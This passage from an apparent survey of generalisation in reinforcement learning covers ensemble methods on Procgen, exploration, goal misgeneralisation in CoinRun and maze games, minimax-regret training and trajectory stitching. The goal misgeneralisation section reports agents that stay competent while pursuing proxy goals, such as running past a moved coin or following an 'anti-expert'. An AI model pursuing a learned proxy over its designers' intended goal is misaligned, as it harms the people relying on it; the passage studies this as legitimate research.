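Suppose the only actions are left and right. If every policy gives left a probability of 0.9, so does the combination. If half the policies give left 0.9 and the other half give right 0.9, the combination gives each action 0.5. During training, LEEP also penalises each policy for differing from the combination, because a theorem in the paper shows that a single policy will do well in the approximate POMDP if each separate policy does well on its own sample and the single policy can closely imitate all of them.

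The researchers tested four linked policies on Procgen games with large generalisation gaps. They compared LEEP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that LEEP also uses to train its separate policies. LEEP scored higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of its random starting policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO by less, which suggests the gain did not come only from having several policies.

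Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of samples only crudely approximates the epistemic POMDP. They could not train more than four policies without a significant slowdown because their graphics processors ran short of memory.

### Exploring when the policies disagree

LEEP acts more randomly when its policies disagree, but random steps explore a maze slowly. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) uses a policy trained to explore. This policy ignores the game's reward and is rewarded for reaching screens that look different from those already seen in the episode. Exploring carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. After training on 200 mazes, the gap between training and test scores was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a policy trained on the game's reward.

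Their method, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten policies trained to maximise the game's reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of them agree. The test is still zero-shot, because the agent changes its behaviour without any further training. The table gives test scores for some of the games after 25 million training steps on 200 levels.

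| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

The Heist result is striking because the agents in Keshari's study did no better than random play on new levels of that game. ExpGen's largest gains are in games where the agent can recover from a wrong turn and has time to look around. In several other games, methods that teach the agent to ignore irrelevant image details do better. Exploring during a test also has dangers outside games, and Zisselman and colleagues warn that a single wrong action can sometimes be disastrous.

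LEEP beat PPO on only three of the 16 games in this comparison: Maze, Heist and BigFish. It scored low on the others partly because it failed to learn the training levels. In StarPilot, for example, it scored 5.3 on those levels, compared with 29.0 for PPO. This may be because LEEP's four policies share the number of training steps that PPO gives to one. These scores therefore count against LEEP as a practical algorithm but are weak evidence against the theory behind it.

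Memory alone does not solve the problem either. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, but hid the walls and the goal. The agent could work out which maze it was in from the effects of its own movements, then follow a memorised route. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones, because it had used its memory to recognise mazes it had already seen.

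### Reachable and unreachable tests

Exploration during training can also improve test performance, but the reason depends on whether the agent could have reached the test states in training. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) separate reachable from unreachable test states, as Witty and colleagues do. An agent that acts optimally in every reachable state will act optimally in any test that begins in one, even if it has only memorised the right actions.

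They tested this in a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent trained from 40 starting states. For the reachable test, the researchers changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable test, they also rearranged the doorways, which the agent cannot move. Agents that took random actions for longer during training did better on both tests, with almost no change in their training scores. In these experiments, the agents kept all their past experience, including their early exploration, and continued to learn from it.

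The improvement on unreachable tests is harder to explain than the improvement on reachable ones, because the agents could not visit the unreachable states. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) suggest that the cause lies in misleading patterns in the training data. They built a small cross-shaped world in which the agent must reach the centre. It has four training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting point. Along the best routes, each colour always goes with the same action, so an agent can succeed by responding to the colour alone. If the agent also visits the other arms of the cross in each task, it sees every colour paired with every action. Colour then no longer predicts the right action, so the agent is more likely to ignore it and to cope with a colour it has never seen.

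The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then trains the agent from wherever it ends up. In the cross-shaped world, this greatly improved performance with a new background colour. On Procgen, Explore-Go was not clearly different from PPO on 11 of the 16 games, and appeared to do better on three and slightly worse on two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent did not find varied enough states.

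*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a later version of this work, finds that the agent must not only visit more states but also learn accurate values for them. Exploratory actions often lead to states from which the agent never tries its preferred action, so its estimate of what would happen next can be badly wrong. In the four-room world, a technique that continues exploring throughout training covered more combinations of states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on unreachable tests. Explore-Go also improved test scores in a first-person maze where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Most of the tasks involved reaching a location, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of wider coverage from that of more accurate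 values.

One generator can produce both kinds of starting state, so both kinds of test can be in-distribution. An average over held-out tasks may therefore combine tests an agent could pass by memorising the reachable states with tests that require it to act well in states it could never have visited.

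## The moved coin

An agent can earn nearly the maximum reward on held-out levels without having learned the goal its designers intended. In the standard CoinRun of Cobbe and colleagues, running to the right-hand end always leads to the coin. Let R be the intended reward, given for touching the coin, and R′ a proxy reward, given for reaching the end. If R and R′ agree on every level the generator can produce, a perfect policy for either earns the same reward, and testing both policies on more of those levels would show no difference.

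### What the agents did

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on levels where the two rewards differ. They trained the agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random place the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

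*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only slightly better than a simple program that just moves right, sometimes jumping, which collected it in 55.50%. Both often ran into the coin on the way past. When the trained agent missed it, it could end up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

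Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and found that doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved behaviour on the test. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the same experiments, estimated from the graph that this change cut the failure rate to about a third of what it had been. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because they had learned that running right was not enough before they had become competent at anything else.

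The coin does not have to appear everywhere in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed it at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and they kept heading for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the region where the cheese could appear in training helped, but the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

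A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. In another of their games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

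Even in CoinRun, "run to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it would have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes where it got that far. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

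### Two ways to fail

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure on unfamiliar tasks. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything useful. Changing the contrast of CoinRun's images can cause this, as they show in their conference slides. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage, because the agent then uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to succeed by following an expert player. When they paired it with an "anti-expert", it followed that player and received a large negative reward, whereas standing still or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

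To define the distinction formally, Langosco and colleagues ask which of two explanations fits the agent's behaviour better. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happens in one episode. One explanation treats the policy as an "agent" pursuing some reward R. The other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without pursuing anything. Averaging over all candidate rewards and all candidate rules gives

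p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt and η_dev are priors, the weights the researcher gives to each reward and each rule before seeing any behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The researcher can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward the policy seems to pursue.

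They checked the definition on artificial trajectories in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each candidate reward was given for reaching one square. For trajectories that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Trajectories that moved at random unless they crossed a memorised path got a probability of 0.07. Those that always reached the true goal also scored 0.9999, so the probability separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but the condition about low reward is needed to tell the wrong goal from the right one.

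Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this condition is vague, because the definition never specifies what counts as low. They propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, which at least marks the point where its performance becomes harmful. Measuring the shortfall from the best policy would not identify that point, because an agent can fall well short of the best policy and still do more good than harm.

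Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Armstrong and colleagues offer a simpler definition without priors, in which an agent misgeneralises if there is some reward R′ such that it behaves like an R′-maximiser in both training and test, but like an R-maximiser only in training. However, one can always invent a reward that a given policy's behaviour maximises. An agent that freezes on unfamiliar levels would then count as pursuing the goal of freezing, and goal misgeneralisation could no longer be distinguished from capability failure. A prior avoids this by giving contrived rewards little weight, but the classification then depends on which goals the researcher finds plausible.

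### One level in a thousand

In the original CoinRun experiment, no training level separated the two goals. Suppose instead that one level in 1,000 does. Returns run from 0 to 1, and an agent that always runs to the end earns 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on the rare ones. Its average return is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

Total failure on the rare levels therefore lowers the average by only 0.1%, so training does little to correct it and may do nothing. If 200 training levels are drawn, as in Procgen's easy mode, there is an 82% chance that none of them distinguishes between the goals.

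Testing is not much better, since a test on 1,000 new levels has a 37% chance of including no rare level. Engineers would need about 1.8 million test levels to be 95% sure of an estimate within 0.1 percentage points, by the Hoeffding bound used earlier for the door classifier. Even a precise estimate would not explain the shortfall, because an agent that heads for the coin and fails once in 1,000 levels gets the same score.

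The average is still right if the rare levels are just as rare after deployment and the reward reflects how much failing on them matters. In that case, the failure lowers average performance by only 0.1%. But the rare levels may become common. Suppose that in training 999 parcels in 1,000 go to reception. A delivery robot that takes every parcel there, ignoring the address, looks excellent. In a building where half the parcels go elsewhere, it fails on half its deliveries. Goal-conditioned methods give the robot its goal as an input, so it has the information it needs, but this does not guarantee that training makes the robot use it.

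In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this arithmetic as a theorem. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a constant C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment, and assume that the remaining levels reward both goals equally well. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it returns some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy after deployment and loses more than βC in true return.

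With α and ε both at 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy could be within 0.1% of optimal in training and then lose more than 90% of the available return. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds one depends on the learning algorithm, the network and how easy each goal is to learn.

### Weighing the worst level

Training can give rare levels more weight by looking at regret. On a level θ, the regret of a policy π is the shortfall from the best possible return:

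G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. A level therefore counts in full, no matter how rarely the generator produces it.

Suppose one agent always runs to the end and earns 99.9% of the maximum on average. Another heads for the coin but fails on one attempt in 100 at every level, so it earns 99%. The runner does better on the usual objective. But its worst regret is 1, on any level where the coin is off its path, while the coin-seeker's worst regret is 0.01, so the coin-seeker does better on minimax regret.

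The seemingly simpler rule of maximising the return on the worst level fails if some levels are impossible. When a wall seals off the coin, every policy earns 0 on that level, so all policies have the same worst-case return and the rule cannot choose between them. Regret on an impossible level is 0 for every policy, so the comparison depends on the levels where the agent could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best return on any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, one policy can play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

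Nobody can check every level, so the training methods include an adversary, a procedure that looks for levels with high regret. One method, robust prioritised level replay, draws levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it keeps. Both need an estimate of the best possible return on a level, and the practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on it. For comparison, the researchers computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible only in simple games.

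They tested these methods in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a second game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, ordinary training succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with the true maximum return was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

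The practical estimate of regret was less reliable. In a game with keys and chests, similar to the one Langosco and colleagues used, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return in them by luck. The highest recorded return is then lower than the best possible return, which makes a level with high regret look like one with low regret.

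An adversary also has to find distinguishing levels before it can emphasise them. When the generator never produced any, ACCEL could still avoid misgeneralisation, but only if its edits could create them. The theorem does not cover levels outside the set the adversary can choose from. It also assumes the reward is correct in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to make mistakes.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no reward there. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at an image representing each candidate and chose the coin. After 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued both candidates equally, with no human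 choice, collected it in 65.42%. The results are not zero-shot, because both agents had trained on levels with moved coins, and the better agent also needed a person to choose between two goals that the original training had not distinguished.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

If several goals earn the same reward in training, reward alone can't determine which one the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026) studied how the agent's earlier training affects this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 squares to reach an object such as a red cross. An agent trained on red crosses earns the same reward whether it has learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses.

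The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, giving 12 + 96 = 108 agents for their main analysis. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, in 100 episodes per pair. With an extra colour and two extra shapes that no agent had pursued in training, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs.

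Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system used to rate chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 64%. For each agent, the scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and used to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores picked the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. This average covers 297 agents, including others that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. A single ranking therefore describes each agent's choices fairly well. The test doesn't show where the ranking comes from, since the scores are derived from the agent's own choices.

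Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect, but the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Colour also had more influence in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preference for shape is therefore a tendency of Brown and Young's networks and objects, and can't be relied on to predict what other agents will choose.

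Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue things and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to that feature and limited its attraction to the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red, but it was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

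### A model of the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model they call latent policy gradients. It represents each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is a weighted sum of these numbers, and a higher value makes the agent more likely to reach the object. All the agents share a table of weights, the saliency matrix, which lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. In each stage, the simulation raises the value of the current goal towards a fixed target.

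A simplified version shows why history matters. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Training splits any change in the goal's value equally between its two features.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
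| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, red crosses already have a value of 0.5 because they are red, so the agent has only 0.5 left to learn. Red and the cross shape each gain half of that, which leaves crosses at 0.25 instead of 0.5. The second stage doesn't involve diamonds, so their value stays the same. In this simplified version, the agent would choose a red diamond (1.25) over the red cross it has just trained on (1.0). A test in mazes that contain only red crosses would not reveal this, because the agents in the last two rows both give the red cross a value of 1.

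The full model has 57 parameters, shared across 298 agents. From an agent's training history alone, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% after a correction for episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, or 71.7% after the correction. These figures are for the data used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same on training histories left out of the fitting. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so the content of an agent's training mattered more than its order.

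Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one kind of network, one algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training and a single run for each agent. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects with only a colour and a shape. They chose those features themselves, so they knew in advance which goals the test had to separate. The designers of a robot for a real building would first have to think of the proxies it might have learned.

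## Familiar starts and goals in new combinations

A robot can pursue the goal its users give it and still fail to reach it from a start it has never paired with that goal in training. A building with 100 locations has 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of a start and a different goal. If the building has two equal wings and no training trip crosses between them, training covers at most 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900 of these pairs.

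To make the other 5,000 trips, the robot has to join parts of trips it has already made, for instance at a lobby that both wings share. This is called combinatorial generalisation, or stitching. Ghugare and colleagues note that researchers also use "stitching" for two other abilities: finding a good route that is rare in the data, and evaluating a policy other than the one that collected the data. A rare route becomes easy to find with enough data, but collecting more data with the same policies cannot add a start and goal pair that those policies never produce.

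### Five states and a missing pair

Ghugare and colleagues study agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They focus on outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, a family of methods that turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning. Each training example consists of a state s, the action a that the recorded agent took there, and a later state from the same trajectory, which serves as the goal g. The policy is trained to predict a from s and g by maximising the average of log π(a | s, g). This assumes that whatever the recorded agent did on its way to g is sensible when g is the goal.

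Their example has five states and two actions, up and right. Two policies each collect half the data. One goes up from state 2 to state 3, then up to state 5. The other goes right from state 1 to state 3, then right to state 4. States 4 and 5 are dead ends. An agent could get from state 2 to state 4 by going up and then right, and the data contain both moves, but no trajectory includes both state 2 and state 4.

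Suppose we pool the data and train a policy to imitate it without giving it a goal. In state 3, half the recorded actions are up and half are right, so the cloned policy chooses each half the time. It therefore makes trips that neither data-collecting policy made.

| Trip | Share of recorded trips | Share of the cloned policy's trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 1/4 |
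| 2 to 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A classic result guarantees that the cloned policy visits each state as often, on average, as the recorded policies do. In both columns, half the trips start in state 1, every trip passes through 3, and half the trips end in 4, but the starts and ends are paired differently. Lemma 4.1 in the paper states that the distribution of state-goal pairs in the data can differ from the distribution that the cloned policy produces. The pair (2, 4) has probability zero in the data, so it would not appear however many trajectories were collected.

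Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalisation by comparing an agent's performance on these two distributions:

average success on the cloned policy's pairs − average success on the recorded pairs

The score is test performance minus training performance, so a shortfall is negative, unlike in the generalisation gap of Kirk and colleagues. If only whole trips count, an agent that always succeeds on the two recorded pairs and always fails on the two missing ones scores 50% − 100%, or −50 points.

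### Why independent draws are not enough

A hold-out test would not detect this agent's flaw. If engineers set aside a tenth of the recorded trajectories, the held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the rest, and none of them joins 2 to 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the held-out error is then an accurate estimate of the error on the kinds of pair the data contain. The agent's action in state 2 with goal 4 does not affect that error, because the pair has zero weight in the average.

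The missing pair is still a more reasonable test than the building with ten unmarked junctions, where nothing in the robot's experience indicated which way to turn. Here the data determine the answer if the states are Markov. What happens after state 3 then doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so an agent that came from state 2 can leave by the same route as one that came from state 1. The Markov assumption, which here relates new tasks to old ones, is already part of reinforcement learning.

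Supervised learning does not use the fact that its data came from a Markov decision process. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, attribute the lack of stitching in imitation methods to this omission. An imitation method therefore treats (2, 4) as simply an input unlike those in its training set.

### Joining paths through the next estimate

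The two main ways to learn a value function treat the crossing at state 3 differently. Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, write them as follows, where the arrow means "move the estimate towards":

Monte Carlo: V(s) ← the return observed after s

Temporal difference: V(s) ← r + γV(s′)

Monte Carlo learning updates its estimates after the episode ends, using the rewards that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the immediate reward r and the current estimate for the next state, s′. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this use of one estimate to improve another bootstrapping, and notes that it allows an update after every step.

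Suppose the goal is state 4, arriving there earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The table shows the estimates each method reaches on the recorded data. Q-learning is a form of TD learning that assumes the agent will take the best known action in the next state.

| State | Monte Carlo | TD, averaging over recorded actions | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

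Every recorded trip from state 2 ended in state 5, so its Monte Carlo value is 0 and does not show that going up leads towards the goal. TD learning first gives state 3 a positive value because of the trips that came from state 1. It then passes this value back to state 2, since the trips that started there went to state 3 next. With Q-learning, the agent learns to go up from 2 and right from 3, a route that appears in no trajectory. Greydanus and Olah write that Monte Carlo averages over real trajectories, while TD averages over all possible paths made by joining those trajectories where they cross. This example has two kinds of trajectory and four such paths.

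Merging paths also reduces the data needed. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) considers a shop that tries 100 designs for a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click through, and 5% of those buy something. Monte Carlo estimates each design's value from about five sales. TD estimates the checkout page's sales rate once, from about 500 sales across all the designs, and multiplies it by each design's click rate. In Cheikhi and Russo's simulation with 120 steps and five states at each step, the mean squared error of TD's value estimates was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's.

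The saving disappears if the designers include the original page design in the state, because trajectories from different designs then no longer meet at the checkout. But if buyers' decisions depend on the design they saw, leaving it out biases the TD estimates.

A neural network causes a similar problem, because it gives similar values to states that it treats as similar, and so merges paths that only pass close to each other. Greydanus and Olah give the example of a long barrier across a grid. Two squares on opposite sides of it are close in a straight line but far apart by any route around it, and an estimator that merges them makes bad updates. Monte Carlo has this problem too, but TD amplifies the errors by building further estimates on them. The method of Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) can reduce this build-up by combining estimates for two shorter trips into one for a longer trip,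 which in principle takes far fewer rounds of bootstrapping.

### Unseen pairs that were in the data

In theory, outcome-conditioned cloning should not stitch trajectories together, yet these methods had scored well on maze tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets meant partly to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing were already in the training distribution. The test starts and goals came from much the same regions as those used to collect the data, so an agent could do well without stitching.

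They collected new data in the same mazes, with either a rolling ball or a four-legged "ant" as the agent. Each data-collecting policy now stayed in its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions, and in each test the agent had to travel from one region to another. They also randomised the direction of travel. In D4RL, the recorded agent's location often determined its direction. In the top row of one maze, for example, it always moved right.

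They tested two cloning methods: RvS, which uses a simple feedforward network, and Decision Transformer, which also takes recent states and actions as input. Both performed poorly on the new pairs. Neither training Decision Transformer on ten million transitions, ten times as many as before, nor adding layers made much difference. These results fit the lemma, since the extra data came from the same policies and so lacked the same pairs.

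The methods occasionally succeeded, and a small experiment suggests why. The researchers trained Decision Transformer ten times on a problem with five states, much like the one above. Three runs reached the goal of the missing pair, but only because they had learned to go up from the starting state regardless of the goal. The other seven had learned to go right in every state whenever the goal was state 4. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the researchers varied the recorded actions so that the starting state alone no longer determined the correct action, all ten runs failed. In a version with seven states, the same change reduced the successful runs from ten to none.

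As with the agents that ran past the coin, several rules fit the training data, and the training score could not distinguish between them. Success on a new start-goal pair is therefore weak evidence of stitching unless the tester has shown that the agent isn't following a rule that ignores the goal.

### Adding the missing pairs

If certain pairs never occur in the data, one remedy is to create them. Ghugare and colleagues do this with temporal data augmentation, which changes the goals in the training data.

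1. Before training, group all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw an ordinary training example: a state s, the action a, and a goal g from later in the same trajectory.
3. With probability 0.5, pick another recorded state w from the same cluster as g. This state, the waypoint, may belong to a different trajectory.
4. Replace g with a state that comes after w in the waypoint's trajectory, and train the policy to take action a for this new goal.

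In the five-state example, the procedure might draw state 2, the action up and the goal 3. State 3 also lies on the way from 1 to 4, so the procedure can replace the goal with 4. The policy then trains on the missing pair of state 2 and goal 4, and it still learns by imitation, without a value function.

Augmentation improved RvS on five of the six ball and ant tasks. It also improved RvS on all four tasks with image inputs, and Decision Transformer on three of them. In one image task, each data-collecting policy had picked up only one of two keys, and the test required picking up both. The largest improvement across all the experiments was a factor of 2.5.

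The method depends on knowing which states are close together. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, which worked better than they expected on images. But it can put two points on opposite sides of a wall in the same cluster, a problem Greydanus and Olah describe. The lemma Ghugare and colleagues use to support the method assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, an assumption that fails when a wall separates them. The lemma also covers only one switch between data-collecting policies, while a long route may need several. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) adds connections between recorded segments in robot datasets. It addresses false neighbours with a learned model that predicts whether and when each proposed connection will reach its target.

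These experiments compared cloning with and without augmentation. They included no TD method, so they could not show that TD learning would have solved the same mazes.

### Moving boxes

The five-state example depends on two trajectories passing through exactly the same state, which seldom happens in realistic tasks. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant walking on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant often crosses its own path, but the fly hardly ever does. They therefore distinguish two forms of stitching:

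- **Exact stitching.** Training includes trips from the start to some waypoint and from that same waypoint to the goal.
- **Generalised stitching.** Training includes trips from the start and trips to the goal, but no waypoint connects them. The agent has to treat two different states as near enough alike.

They also distinguish closed tests from open ones. In a closed test, the agent can complete every task without leaving the states it saw in training. In an open test, efficient solutions are likely to pass through new states, so the agent may fail because an unfamiliar state confuses it, not because it can't join familiar trips.

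To control all this, the researchers built a grid without walls in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target squares. In the Quarters task, the boxes start in one quarter of the board, and the training goal always lies in an adjacent quarter. The test goal lies in the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agent can reach by making two familiar moves in a row. In the Few-to-Many task, some boxes are already on their targets when each training episode starts, so the agent only has to move the rest, but in the test it has to move all of them.

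Unlike the agents in Ghugare and colleagues' study, these agents learned online, collecting 500 million transitions themselves. Each chose its actions from a critic's scores, without a separate actor. The researchers trained TD and Monte Carlo versions of both deep Q-networks (DQN) and C-learning. They also trained contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a Monte Carlo method that learns to distinguish between states picked at random and states that actually followed.

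On a 6-by-6 Quarters board with one box, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in both training and the diagonal test. CRL and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning did far worse on the diagonal test than in training. The five-state example predicts this result. But DQN also deteriorated with more boxes, and its test success rate was 0% with four.

This is probably because the test becomes open. One box has 36 possible positions, while four boxes have 58,905 possible arrangements. The agent should carry all the boxes to the adjacent quarter before moving any of them on. If it takes one straight to the diagonal quarter while others are still on the way, it creates an arrangement that never appeared in training. Watching the agents confirmed that these failures became more common with more boxes.

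In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) study agents that know each element of a state but have never seen those elements in that combination. They found that value-based methods struggled because their value estimates were unreliable in such states. Imitating successful trajectories with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, worked better. An algorithm that is good at joining familiar states can therefore be the worse choice when the states themselves are new.

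Few-to-Many gave a different result. On a 5 by 5 board, agents trained to move two boxes while a third was already in place, then had to move all three. Every method except the Monte Carlo version of DQN had a fairly small gap between training and test performance, and the TD version of DQN had almost none. CRL also did well when trained to move three boxes and tested on four. The researchers attributed the Monte Carlo version's failure mainly to poor exploration.

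So Monte Carlo methods can stitch, at least here. Few-to-Many is a closed test, although it tests generalised stitching, which sounds harder than exact stitching. It also becomes familiar quickly, because once an agent has put one of the three boxes on its target, the remaining task is just like those in training. The Monte Carlo methods did not close the gap in the one-box Quarters task, where the theory gives TD a clear advantage.

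### Larger critics

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the critic's two hidden layers of 256 units with eight layers of 1,024. On Few-to-Many, the larger critic raised test success and narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. They concluded that network size mattered considerably more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. Quasimetric networks, which have the triangle inequality built in, did not help on this benchmark.

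The later conference version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, says more cautiously in its abstract that TD methods stitch slightly better and that their advantage shrinks as networks grow. This wording fits the evidence better. The researchers tested larger critics only on Few-to-Many, where most small critics already did well, so the results give no reason to think that a larger critic would fix the failures with four boxes in Quarters.

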